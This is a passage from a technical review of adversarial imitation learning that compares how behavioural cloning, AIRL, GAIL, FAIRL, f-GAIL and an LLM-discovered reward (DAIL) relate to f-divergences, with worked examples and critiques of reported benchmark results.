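KL(ρ_E(s,a) || ρ_π(s,a)) = KL(ρ_E(s) || ρ_π(s)) + E_{ρ_E(s)}[KL(π_E(·|s) || π(·|s))]

The last term is the cloning objective. In the two-state world, where the demonstrator always moves out of A and the learner does so half the time, the state part is about 0.026. The demonstrator spends a tenth of its time in A, so the action part is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.069. State B has only one action, so it adds nothing. The two parts sum to 0.095, which is the forward KL between the state-action marginals.

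Cloning therefore differs from forward KL matching only in omitting the state-mismatch term. It differs from AIRL and GAIL in its choice of divergence as well, so either difference could explain why those adversarial methods did better. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to separate the two explanations.

### Matching whole trajectories

Ke and colleagues start from a different object, the distribution of whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The first two are the same for the demonstrator and the learner, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains of the forward KL is a sum of log(π_E/π) over the steps of the demonstrator's runs. For runs that end with probability 1 − γ after each step, this comes to

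KL(trajectories of π_E || trajectories of π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_{ρ_E(s)}[KL(π_E(·|s) || π(·|s))]

Ke and colleagues use runs of fixed length T, so T replaces 1/(1 − γ). Either way, cloning minimises the forward KL between trajectories. In the two-state world this KL is 10 × 0.069 ≈ 0.693, or log 2, because the demonstrator's first action is always to move and the learner copies it half the time.

The marginal divergence is never larger than the trajectory divergence. If we draw a trajectory and keep only one state-action pair from it (the last one, if runs end at random), that pair follows the state-action marginal. Many trajectories lead to the same pair, and grouping these trajectories averages their density ratios, which can't increase the average of a convex function of those ratios. In the example, the forward KL drops from 0.693 to 0.095 because the marginal leaves out information about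 the order of events, such as when the learner left A.

Whole trajectories are hard to compare from samples because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Fu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested an earlier method that classifies whole trajectories and found that it overfits easily. On the simulated Ant robot, with 50 demonstrations, it scored 461, against 1,239 for AIRL, 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the demonstrator.

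Reverse KL between trajectories has a similar formula, with both averages taken over the learner's behaviour:

KL(trajectories of π || trajectories of π_E) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_{ρ_π(s)}[KL(π(·|s) || π_E(·|s))]

If the demonstrator can answer queries, as in DAgger, the learner can reduce this divergence directly by comparing its actions with the demonstrator's in the states the learner visits. It then needs only the ratio of the two policies, which is easier to estimate than the ratio of the marginals.

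Ke and colleagues associate DAgger with total variation, but the link is looser than in the other cases. They prove that

TV(trajectories) ≤ T × E_{ρ_π(s)}[TV(π_E(·|s), π(·|s))]

Pinsker's inequality then bounds the right-hand side using the average forward KL between action choices. DAgger minimises this KL rather than total variation itself, and so limits total variation indirectly.

The bound can be useless. In one example, the demonstrator stays on a track, while the learner leaves it at once and reaches states where it can copy the demonstrator perfectly. Over a run of 100 steps, the learner disagrees with the demonstrator only once, so the average disagreement is 0.01. But the two never produce the same trajectory, so the total variation between their trajectory distributions is 1, which equals the bound of 100 × 0.01. If the policy class can't represent good behaviour on the track,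 a learner like this may even minimise DAgger's loss.

### Does cloning match states after all?

The two frameworks seem to disagree about whether behavioural cloning takes the state marginal into account. In the first, cloning ignores it, but in the second, cloning minimises an upper bound on the divergence between state-action marginals, which include the state marginal.

Both descriptions are right. Let c be the average KL between action choices that cloning minimises. By the chain rule, the forward KL between state-action marginals is the state part plus c, and by the trajectory inequality it is at most c/(1 − γ). Subtracting c gives

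KL(ρ_E(s) || ρ_π(s)) ≤ c × γ/(1 − γ)

If c reaches zero, the state marginals match exactly. Reaching zero requires unlimited data and a policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that cloning and adversarial methods both recover the demonstrator's policy at the optimum, so the gap in performance puzzled them.

When c is small but not zero, the state part of the divergence can still be large, because the factor γ/(1 − γ) can be large. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the demonstrator in the two-state world always stays in A, while the learner moves from A to B with probability 0.01 at each step. The learner's cloning objective is −log 0.99, about 0.010. But B is absorbing, so the learner spends about half of its discounted time there, and the state part of the divergence is 0.69. If B instead sent the agent straight back to A, the cloning objective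 would still be 0.010, but the state part would fall to about 0.010.

Behavioural cloning penalises both mistakes equally. An objective that includes the state marginal penalises the mistake that can't be undone far more heavily, so a learner with limited capacity would focus on avoiding it.

The bound doesn't extend to reverse KL, which can be infinite even when c is small. Low cloning loss is therefore weak evidence of how a learner would score on AIRL's objective.

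### The dispute over AIRL

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reject the AIRL row of the table. They classify AIRL as a biased approximation to forward KL between trajectories. In the main text, they deny that it minimises reverse KL between state marginals. Ghasemipour and colleagues had instead claimed that it minimises reverse KL between state-action marginals, which *f-IRL* addresses in its appendix.

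The forward KL comes from the way Fu and colleagues justified AIRL. Its classifier has a special form:

D(s,a) = exp g(s,a) / (exp g(s,a) + π(a|s))

Only g is learned, since the learner's own action probabilities are known. With this D, the reward log D − log(1 − D) becomes g(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the policy step maximises g plus an entropy bonus. Fu and colleagues intended g to estimate the demonstrator's reward. They worked within maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy. Its objective is to find the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely, which is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the demonstrator's trajectories to those of the policy optimal for g.

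Behavioural cloning minimises KL(π_E || π) over the demonstrator's states. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes maximum likelihood IRL as minimising the same divergence, with the added constraint that π must be optimal for some reward function. If the reward can be any function of state and action, this constraint rules out only policies that give some action zero probability, because any other policy π is optimal for the reward log π when there is an entropy bonus. So maximum likelihood IRL differs from cloning only through the limits placed on the reward function.

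#### The reward update

To follow the likelihood gradient, AIRL would need samples from the policy optimal for g. It has only demonstrations and the learner's runs, so it reweights those. It computes the weights as if the optimal policy visited the learner's states and chose action a with probability exp g(s,a). When the learner is optimal for g, this assumption is correct only if exp g = π.

But an optimal classifier has exp g = uπ, where u is the density ratio. The two conditions hold together only if u = 1, meaning the learner already matches the demonstrator. Ni and colleagues, and separately Arenz and Neumann, conclude that the reward update is biased until then. The critics are right that AIRL's reward update isn't forward KL minimisation, though both stop at the same point.

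#### The policy update

Ni and colleagues then use the equation exp g = uπ to argue that AIRL doesn't minimise reverse KL. Since u changes with the policy, g can't be a fixed reward function.

That inference doesn't hold, because the policy trains on g − log π, which equals log u whatever g represents. A shifting g is a problem for recovering the demonstrator's reward, but it doesn't affect this identity. If g can be any function of state and action, the classifier can still represent any density ratio despite its special form, and the three-line derivation still applies.

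It is also possible to see how much of g shifts. Writing out uπ gives

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

The first term is fixed, and only the ratio of state marginals changes during training. For the original two-state learner, g is −0.60 for moving out of A and 0.10 in B, and both values go to 0 as the learner approaches the demonstrator.

The objection is stronger when g is restricted. Fu and colleagues also tried building g from a reward for the current state plus a shaping term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), to obtain a reward that carries over to other environments. Two actions that lead to the same next state then have the same g, even if the demonstrator uses only one of them. In that case the classifier can't reach its optimum, so the derivation fails at its first line.

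In the experiments that Ghasemipour and colleagues labelled "AIRL", the classifier was an ordinary one without the special form. Ni and colleagues call this version f-MAX-RKL and agree that it minimises reverse KL. In their tests it did much better than their implementation of AIRL. With one demonstration on HalfCheetah, it scored 8,688 against AIRL's 2,367, and on Ant 3,585 against −55. They report that AIRL failed on every task except HalfCheetah, even after heavy tuning. They also say they restricted the baselines' classifiers and rewards to states, so these scores don't test the equivalence for an unrestricted g.

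Both readings can be true of AIRL, because its policy and reward updates have different objectives. One reading describes the policy update and compares state-action marginals, while the other describes the reward update and compares trajectories. Fu and colleagues derived the policy update from a reverse KL between trajectory distributions, but its target is the distribution implied by the current g, not the demonstrator's. The reverse KL reading remains common. For example, *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), a paper on training language models from demonstrations, credits AIRL's adversarial training with making the reverse KL between state-action marginals tractable.

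#### Large policy steps

Arenz and Neumann accept that the procedure minimises reverse KL but point to a detail that the three-line derivation hides. In f-MAX, the reward log u stays frozen during the policy step. In AIRL only g is frozen, and −log π changes along with the policy. If π₀ is the policy that the classifier was trained on, AIRL's policy step maximises

E_{ρ_π}[g − log π] = −KL(ρ_π || ρ_E) + KL(ρ_π(s) || ρ_{π₀}(s))

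The last term has zero gradient at π₀, so small steps still follow the gradient of the reverse KL. For large steps, it rewards the learner for moving away from its old state marginal. A frozen log u has the same flaw, and its extra term is at least as large because it is the KL between state-action marginals, which is never smaller than the KL between state marginals.

Arenz and Neumann claim that AIRL does not have this flaw. They state a lemma that any policy scoring higher than π₀ on AIRL's objective has a lower reverse KL from the demonstrator, however large the step. The earlier two-state case (γ = 0.9) is a counterexample. There the demonstrator moves with probability 0.5, the learner moves with probability 0.8, and freezing log u leads to a learner that never leaves A. The optimum of AIRL's objective is to move with probability 0.28, which is a smaller change but still overshoots the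 demonstrator's 0.5, and the reverse KL rises from 0.037 to 0.060.

The error seems to be an extra factor of 1 − γ. AIRL's objective equals the average of the frozen log u minus a penalty for changing the policy, which is KL(π || π₀) averaged over the learner's states. Arenz and Neumann derive this penalty from the KL between trajectory distributions, but their expression for that KL includes the extra factor. Without it, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ) times larger, or 10 times in this example, and the guarantee follows from the trajectory inequality.

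## How does the choice of divergence change what the learner does?

Every f-divergence is zero when the learner's marginal equals the demonstrator's, so the choice of divergence doesn't affect the final result if the learner reaches an exact match. When the learner can't match exactly, the choice matters because divergences rank imperfect matches differently. It also matters during training, because each divergence gives the learner a different reward.

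### Left, right or straight into the obstacle

Ke and colleagues use the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner's policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it has only one peak.

To put numbers on this, let −1 be a left turn and +1 a right turn. The demonstrator makes each half of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around the intended angle. The learner's curve has the same width, and only its centre can move. These are the divergences for two possible centres:

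| Learner steers | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead (0) | 11.8 | 0.67 | 9.1 |
| Right (+1) | 24.3 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it penalises a learner that gives any of them a very low probability. A curve centred on +1 makes left turns almost impossible, while a curve centred on 0 misses both turns but is closer to the left turns. For a bell curve of fixed width, forward KL depends on the centre only through the mean squared distance to the demonstrated angles, so the best centre is their average. Here the average is 0, so the learner drives into the obstacle. Letting the width vary doesn't help much, since the best width is about 1 and the most likely action is still straight ahead.

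Forward KL is called mode-covering because it pushes the learner to give probability to every mode, or peak, of the demonstrator's distribution. Reverse KL is mode-seeking. It averages over the learner's own actions, so it penalises actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. If the demonstrator turns left and right equally often, a learner that always turns right has a reverse KL of only log 2, or about 0.69.

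Ke and colleagues argue that when a learner can't match everything the demonstrator does, copying one mode is safer because the learner then does something the demonstrator has done. This argument is convincing for avoiding obstacles, but less so when variety is part of the task, as for a game player who has to stay unpredictable.

The dilemma comes from the policy class. A policy with two peaks could match the demonstrator exactly, and all three divergences would be zero.

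### Testing the idea on small problems

Ke and colleagues compared divergences on a bandit, a single-state decision problem, with three actions: a, b and c. The demonstrator picks a and b half of the time each. The learner can choose only among three policies: always a, always b, or a mixed policy M that picks a and b with probability 0.28 each and c with probability 0.44. Minimising forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence led the learner to choose M, even though the demonstrator never picks c. Minimising reverse KL led it to choose a policy that always picks one of the demonstrated actions.

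Forward KL is infinite for "always a", which never does b, and 0.58 for M. Reverse KL is 0.69 for "always a" and infinite for M. The Jensen-Shannon values are much closer together, at 0.216 for "always a" and 0.184 for M. They would be equal if M picked c exactly half of the time, and if M picked c more often than that, Jensen-Shannon would be lower for the single action, as reverse KL is. Ke and colleagues also found Jensen-Shannon between the two KLs when they varied the probability of c. In the driver example it agrees with reverse KL, so calling it simply mode-covering is misleading.

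Ke and colleagues' other small test was a 3 × 3 grid with an undesirable centre square and noise in the controls and transitions. The demonstrations go around the centre on either side. They enumerated every policy in the class and computed its exact divergence. The best policy under reverse KL took one of the two routes, while the best under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon went between them.

Real algorithms have to estimate the divergence from samples. For the policies with the lowest estimated divergence, the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon estimates were often far below the true values. With policy gradient training, as with enumeration, the reverse KL learner settled on one mode, while the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon learners did not.

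These tests show clearly what kind of policy each divergence leads to when the policy class forces a compromise. They don't show how often that happens in practice, since Ke and colleagues chose policy classes that rule out an exact match.

Their larger experiments don't settle this either. They compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning and had only one mode, so the experiments don't test how either method handles multiple modes. Both algorithms tended to get stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed the true reward into the learner's training signal with a weight of 20%. Reverse KL finished higher on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two were similar on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. Because the learners could see part of the true reward, this isn't a clean comparison of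 imitation methods.

### From divergence to reward

With single-mode demonstrations and a flexible policy, the divergence acts mainly through the reward assignment function. It is convenient to write these functions in terms of ℓ = log u, the logit of an ideal classifier:

| Reward | Formula | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| GAIL, −log(1 − D) | log(1 + exp ℓ) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
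| GAIL, log D | −log(1 + exp(−ℓ)) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| f-MAX with forward KL | exp ℓ | 0.14 | 1 | 7.39 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ exp ℓ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |

At ℓ = −2 the learner visits a state-action pair about seven times as often as the demonstrator does, and at ℓ = 2 the ratio is reversed.

There is a simple test for whether a reward belongs to an f-divergence. By the envelope argument, the reward that lowers D_f is r(u) = u f'(u) − f(u), and its slope is u f''(u). Since f is convex, this slope is never negative, so the reward must never fall as u rises. In words, the learner should earn at least as much for going where it goes too rarely as for going where it goes too often. The converse also holds for smooth rewards. Given any r that rises with u, the function

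f(u) = u ∫₁ᵘ r(v)/v² dv

is convex, has f(1) = 0, and gives back r. Four of the five rewards in the table pass this test. FAIRL's does not.

#### The two versions of GAIL

Papers use the name GAIL for methods with two different rewards. The reward −log(1 − D) is nearly flat when ℓ is very negative and grows when ℓ is positive, so it mostly rewards visits to neglected places. The reward log D is nearly flat when ℓ is positive and falls steeply as ℓ becomes more negative, so it mostly punishes visits to overused places. Ghasemipour and colleagues define GAIL with log D, so they write that its reward only discourages excess visits. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* defines GAIL with −log(1 − D) and describes it in the opposite way. It calls the log D version "GAIL-heuristic" and lists that version's divergence as unnamed.

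For r = log D, the formula above gives, up to terms that don't matter, f(u) = (1 + u) log((1 + u)/(2u)), which corresponds to twice the KL divergence from the midpoint of the two marginals to the demonstrator's marginal. The learner minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence only when r = −log(1 − D).

Changing the divergence can reverse the learner's choice of policy. In Ke and colleagues' bandit, a learner that minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence chooses the mixed policy M. A learner that minimises the divergence behind log D chooses "always a", because that divergence is 0.26 for "always a" but infinite for M, which sometimes picks an action the demonstrator never takes.

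### Rewards that keep a run going or cut it short

The sign of the reward matters when the learner can affect how long a run lasts, because each extra step always adds a positive reward under −log(1 − D) and a negative one under log D.

Suppose the demonstrator reaches a goal in 10 steps, which ends the run, and γ = 0.99. A perfect imitator has D = 0.5 throughout and receives 0.69 per step under −log(1 − D), for a discounted total of 6.6. A learner that loiters forever in states where D = 0.2 receives 0.22 per step, but its discounted total is 22.3. Retraining the classifier lowers D for the loitering states, but loitering still gives a higher total until D drops below about 0.06.

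The opposite happens with log D when a fall ends the run. A robot that walks perfectly forever receives −0.69 per step, a discounted total of −69. A robot that behaves badly for 10 steps, with D = 0.1, and then falls receives only −22. Falling gives the higher total unless the classifier assigns those 10 steps a probability below about 0.0007.

Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this "reward bias" in 2018 with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an adversarial method that learns a reward for the state after a run has ended. The bias can also raise a method's score without improving its imitation. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that in some environments even a constant reward can do better than these functions. A constant reward contains no information about the demonstrations, so a high score in a task where runs end on failure is weak evidence of imitation.

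AIRL's reward can have either sign, but under an ideal classifier its average is minus the reverse KL, so the average is never positive. An imperfect learner therefore has some incentive to end episodes early. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports results consistent with this. AIRL and the log D reward both did poorly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and the paper suggests that their mostly negative rewards encouraged early endings. On its MuJoCo tasks, where every run lasted exactly 1,000 steps and the incentive was therefore absent, AIRL was slightly ahead of GAIL.

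### FAIRL has the right value but the wrong gradient

Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced FAIRL because they believed that f-MAX's forward KL reward, u, gives the learner no signal, since its average is always 1. They replaced it with −u log u, whose average under an ideal classifier is

E_{ρ_π}[−u log u] = −E_{ρ_E}[log u] = −KL(ρ_E || ρ_π)

so maximising it seems to minimise forward KL. But the policy step holds the reward fixed, and what matters then is which actions earn more, not what the average happens to be.

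A bandit with two actions is enough to see the problem:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| f-MAX reward, u | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| FAIRL reward, −u log u | 0.15 | −0.28 |

The learner should choose action 2 more often. The average of u is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, as it would be for any learner that tries both actions. The "no signal" argument is wrong because the value of this average does not determine its gradient. Action 2 gets a higher reward than action 1, so the policy step makes the learner choose it more often.

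FAIRL's average reward is 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.28, about −0.020, which is the negative of the forward KL. However, action 1 now has a higher reward than action 2. If the learner moves to (0.7, 0.3), its average reward under the fixed function rises to 0.023, but the forward KL also rises, to 0.087. Refitting the classifier doesn't help, because action 1 still has the higher reward. Repeated small steps take the learner to "always action 1", where the forward KL is infinite.

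FAIRL's reward is −f(u), whereas the envelope argument gives u f'(u) − f(u). For reverse KL, f(u) = −log u, so u f'(u) is −1 everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant. Using −f(u) therefore works for AIRL. For forward KL, the missing term u f'(u) is u log u + u, which is larger than the reward itself whenever u is above 1.

Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed the odd shape. They observe that FAIRL encourages the learner to visit places where it goes slightly more often than the demonstrator, and severely punishes it for visiting places where the demonstrator goes more often. They interpret this as covering the demonstrator's distribution from the outside inwards, but in the bandit it drives the learner away from that distribution. Later papers, such as that of Ni and colleagues, still list FAIRL as optimising forward KL between state-action marginals.

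#### Why did it train at all?

FAIRL nevertheless performed about as well as AIRL in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments. The reason is unsettled, but several details of their setup may be relevant.

FAIRL's reward, −u log u, rises with u until u = 1/e (about 0.37), then falls. An untrained learner spends most of its time in places the demonstrator rarely visits, and FAIRL ranks pairs correctly there, giving a reward of 0.03 at ℓ = −5 and 0.27 at ℓ = −2. The reward could therefore bring a poor learner closer to the demonstrator and start to push it away only when the two nearly match.

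During training, they saved the version of the policy with the best average return under the true reward on 10 test episodes. This would hide such a reversal, because a run that improved and then got worse would be represented by its best version.

Tuning probably mattered too. The search over reward scales covered 64 to 256 for FAIRL and 2 to 16 for AIRL, and FAIRL's classifier used much weaker gradient penalties. On Ant, AIRL performed well over a wider range of settings than FAIRL. Even with the logits limited to between −10 and 10, FAIRL's reward ranges from about −220,000 to 0.37, so one step at the minimum cancels the reward from about 600,000 steps at the maximum.

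The entropy bonus pulls the learner back towards random choices, but in the two-action bandit it outweighs FAIRL's push near a match only when the reward scale is below 1, far below the scales searched in the experiments.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* compared all methods under the same settings and found that FAIRL did poorly on both MuJoCo and MinAtar. The paper attributes this to the exponential, unbounded penalty at positive ℓ. Another possible cause is that the reward changes in the wrong direction near a match, and the experiment can't separate the two.

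### Bounding the reward

Unbounded rewards also cause trouble when they push the learner in the right direction. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, tried Ke and colleagues' algorithm on four MuJoCo tasks. Their initial runs with forward and reverse KL all failed to finish because the policy gradients exploded. When they limited the size of the gradients, the forward KL version trained, though not as well as their own method, but the reverse KL version produced nearly useless policies.

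They blame the way the original algorithm turns network outputs into rewards. For forward KL, the reward is the exponential of a raw output, so an output of 20 gives a reward of more than 100 million. Such choices can work for an image generator trained by backpropagation, but in reinforcement learning the reward directly multiplies the policy gradient.

Their solution is to choose the reward first. They pass the network's output through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and then apply the inverse of f* to get T for the variational bound. Any extreme numbers then occur in the classifier's loss instead of the policy's reward. With 20 demonstrations and 10 random seeds per setting, all four divergences they tried gave near-optimal policies on all four tasks. With a single demonstration, forward KL and total variation did slightly better than GAIL.

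The divergences differed more in performance when the demonstrations contained states but no actions. In that setting, forward KL and total variation performed best on Hopper, reverse KL on HalfCheetah, and GAIL's divergence and total variation on Walker. No divergence came close to the demonstrator's performance on Ant.

Forward KL's success contradicts the claim that f-MAX can't use it. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that it works because their discriminator is never optimal. In the bandit calculation, however, the gradient is correct even with an optimal discriminator, so this explanation isn't needed.

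The sigmoid also changes what the learner minimises. If we maximise the variational bound with the reward restricted to between 0 and 1, the best reward for forward KL is u capped at 1, so all the places the learner neglects get the same reward. For reverse KL, the best reward is log u − 1 cut off at 0 and 1, which is zero wherever u is below e (about 2.7). The learner therefore has nothing to learn from when it nearly matches the expert. The reverse KL learner still trained, perhaps because the classifier was far from its optimum or because the reinforcement learning algorithm rescales small reward differences. These experiments compare bounded variants of the divergences, and the shared bound may partly explain the similar results.

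### Learning the divergence

If no divergence is best for every task, perhaps an algorithm can choose one for each. *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains a third neural network, alongside the policy and T, to represent the conjugate f*. The network's structure ensures that f* is convex. The condition f(1) = 0 requires the smallest value of f*(t) − t to be zero, so after each update the algorithm estimates this value and shifts the curve to make it zero.

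Training the discriminator then maximises the variational bound over both T and f*. Zhang and colleagues reason that the divergence showing the largest gap between demonstrator and learner gives the most guidance. As stated, however, the maximum doesn't exist unless the marginals already agree, because multiplying f by 10 leaves it convex with f(1) = 0 and makes the divergence ten times larger. The divergence f-GAIL finds must therefore depend on the network and on how long it trains.

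The learned curves weren't arbitrary, though. They were consistent across dataset sizes, and similar tasks such as Hopper and Walker produced similar curves.

Zhang and colleagues compared f-GAIL with five baselines on six control tasks. The table gives average returns on four of them, using the smallest dataset for each. RKL-VIM is Ke and colleagues' algorithm with reverse KL.

| Task | Trajectories | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | RKL-VIM | f-GAIL |
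|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,501 | 2,211 | 4,047 | 2,276 | 3,194 | 4,481 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,593 | 3,129 | 1,413 | 2,328 | 1,200 | 2,996 |
| Walker | 4 | 5,657 | 848 | 2,728 | 1,327 | 3,577 | 4,448 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 10,400 | 5,391 | 7,268 | 7,034 | 5,772 | 9,180 |

f-GAIL usually came first, but not always, despite the paper's statement that it outperformed all baselines in all tasks. Behavioural cloning beat it on Hopper with four trajectories, and AIRL beat it on HalfCheetah with 25, by 4,501 to 4,445.

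The fixed divergences show no stable ranking. AIRL and RKL-VIM both aim to minimise reverse KL, yet one scored 1,327 on Walker and the other 3,577, while on Hopper AIRL was well ahead. When two implementations of the same divergence differ this much, it is hard to attribute the other gaps in the table to the choice of divergence.

Every adversarial method also trained on fewer state-action pairs than Ho and Ermon had used for GAIL, with 1 million instead of 25 million on HalfCheetah and 21 million instead of 75 million on Humanoid. With the longer training and the same number of trajectories, GAIL had exceeded its demonstrator on both tasks. f-GAIL's advantage may therefore be partly that it learns faster.

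### Searching for a reward function

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* searches for the reward function directly, without first choosing a divergence. The search starts from four existing reward functions: AIRL's, FAIRL's and the two versions of GAIL's. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the code and scores of two parent functions and writes new candidates that combine them. The system scores each candidate by training a policy with it to convergence and measuring the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations. This distance measures how far probability mass would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The best candidates become parents for the next round.

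The search took three hours and tried 200 functions on a single MinAtar game, Space Invaders. The winner was

r = ½ sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh ℓ + 1)

and the paper calls imitation with this reward DAIL, for discovered adversarial imitation learning. Because ½(tanh ℓ + 1) is the sigmoid of 2ℓ, the formula is just the product of two sigmoids. It pays 0.002 at ℓ = −2, 0.25 at a match and 0.86 at ℓ = 2.

On Space Invaders, DAIL had a 20% lower Wasserstein distance and a 12.5% higher return than GAIL, the best of the starting functions. The more important test used two other MinAtar games and five MuJoCo tasks, none of which were part of the search, with 10 demonstrations each and 16 random seeds. DAIL clearly beat all four starting functions on MinAtar. On MuJoCo it had the best mean, but its median was slightly below AIRL's.

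Its lead over GAIL also depends on how the discriminator is regularised. The paper tried five options on the three MinAtar games, and these are the average returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator 1:

| Discriminator regularisation | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
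| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Switching the regulariser changes GAIL's score by up to 0.53, more than switching the reward function does under any one regulariser. The search used a gradient penalty, one of the settings where DAIL is ahead.

The paper explains DAIL's performance by the values of ℓ that occur in training. Most lie between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that the paper associates with nearly random behaviour. In that tail, DAIL's reward is less than 1% of its value at a match, while GAIL's is 18%. An ablation supports this explanation. Either sigmoid alone did worse than the product, and the flatter one, which gives the most reward for bad behaviour, did worst.

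Survival bias may be a simpler explanation for part of the MinAtar result. DAIL's reward is always positive and the games vary in length, so this bias helps DAIL against AIRL and the log D reward. It can't explain DAIL's lead over GAIL, because GAIL's reward is also positive.

DAIL's reward can be justified by an f-divergence, although the paper says it doesn't correspond to a valid one and therefore lacks theoretical guarantees. The function wouldn't work as −f(u) for a convex f, but it rises smoothly with u, so the integral formula above turns it into a convex f with f(1) = 0. In runs of fixed length, with an accurate classifier, small policy steps on DAIL's reward do reduce an f-divergence. FAIRL's reward, which the search began with, has no such justification.

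## Does matching states explain why adversarial imitation beat behavioural cloning?

On simulated robots with few demonstrations, adversarial imitation does far better than behavioural cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap. The first is that matching the demonstrator's states helps, because the reward in common tasks depends more on the state than on the action. The second is that mode-seeking helps, especially with little data, because a learner should produce only runs that the demonstrator might have produced.

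FAIRL was used to test whether state matching or the direction of the KL explains why adversarial imitation beat behavioural cloning, because it was intended to combine cloning's forward KL with AIRL's state matching. If the direction of the KL explained the difference, FAIRL should do about as badly as cloning.

### The benchmark

Ghasemipour and colleagues trained demonstrators on four MuJoCo tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. They recorded 4, 16 or 32 trajectories per task and, following earlier papers, kept only every twentieth state-action pair, so a full run of 1,000 steps supplied 50 pairs. They trained every method with three random seeds. These are the average returns when the learner always takes its most likely action:

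| Trajectories | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| 4 | AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| 16 | Cloning | 641 | 258 | 656 | 2,543 |
| 16 | AIRL | 8,132 | 5,811 | 4,499 | 3,417 |
| 16 | FAIRL | 8,275 | 6,267 | 4,824 | 3,429 |
| 32 | Cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
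| 32 | AIRL | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| 32 | FAIRL | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| | DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

Both adversarial methods reach at least 80% of DAgger's return in every setting. On HalfCheetah and Ant, behavioural cloning never exceeds about a tenth of DAgger's return.

Since FAIRL did as well as AIRL, Ghasemipour and colleagues ruled out the direction of the KL as the main cause and wrote that the results "conclusively" point to state matching. They took DAgger's similar scores as further support, because DAgger was designed to fix the mismatch between the learner's states and the demonstrator's. They left the mode-seeking hypothesis open, since testing it would require demonstrators with several modes.

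### What else differed?

FAIRL's reward doesn't follow the gradient of the forward KL, so its success isn't evidence of what minimising that divergence does. Arumugam and colleagues' forward KL learner is better evidence, because its reward rises with the density ratio (up to a cap) and it still reached near-optimal returns. So a learner can do well on tasks like these without reverse KL, and that half of the conclusion still holds.

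The other half is weaker, because the adversarial learners could also practise in the environment, while cloning had only the recorded pairs. Every learner in the comparison that practised also either matched states or got extra help from the demonstrator, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of practice.

DAgger doesn't fill this gap. Its loss is the same as cloning's and has no term for the state marginal, so if anything it shows that a learner can do without one. It also had far more data than cloning. It ran for 8,000 steps in each of 200 rounds, and the demonstrator labelled every state it reached, giving 1.6 million labels. The largest cloning dataset had about 1,600.

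The cloning scores are themselves odd. On Walker, the return fell from 1,804 to 656 when the number of trajectories rose from 4 to 16. That fall may be due to chance, since the first figure has a standard deviation of 1,286 over three seeds. But scores on Ant also stayed close to zero at every dataset size, whereas Ho and Ermon's clone had scored 1,612 on Ant with four trajectories, even though it learned from a weaker demonstrator.

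The network architecture may partly explain why behavioural cloning did worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues gave the clone the demonstrator's architecture, in which the same hidden layers feed both the average action and the amount of randomness. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) observed that learning a stochastic policy with shared hidden layers badly hurts cloning, so they used a deterministic policy instead.

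Choosing checkpoints by their true return may also have inflated the adversarial methods' scores. But it can't account for much of the gap, because the cloned policies were selected the same way and still scored −62 on HalfCheetah.

### Missing states

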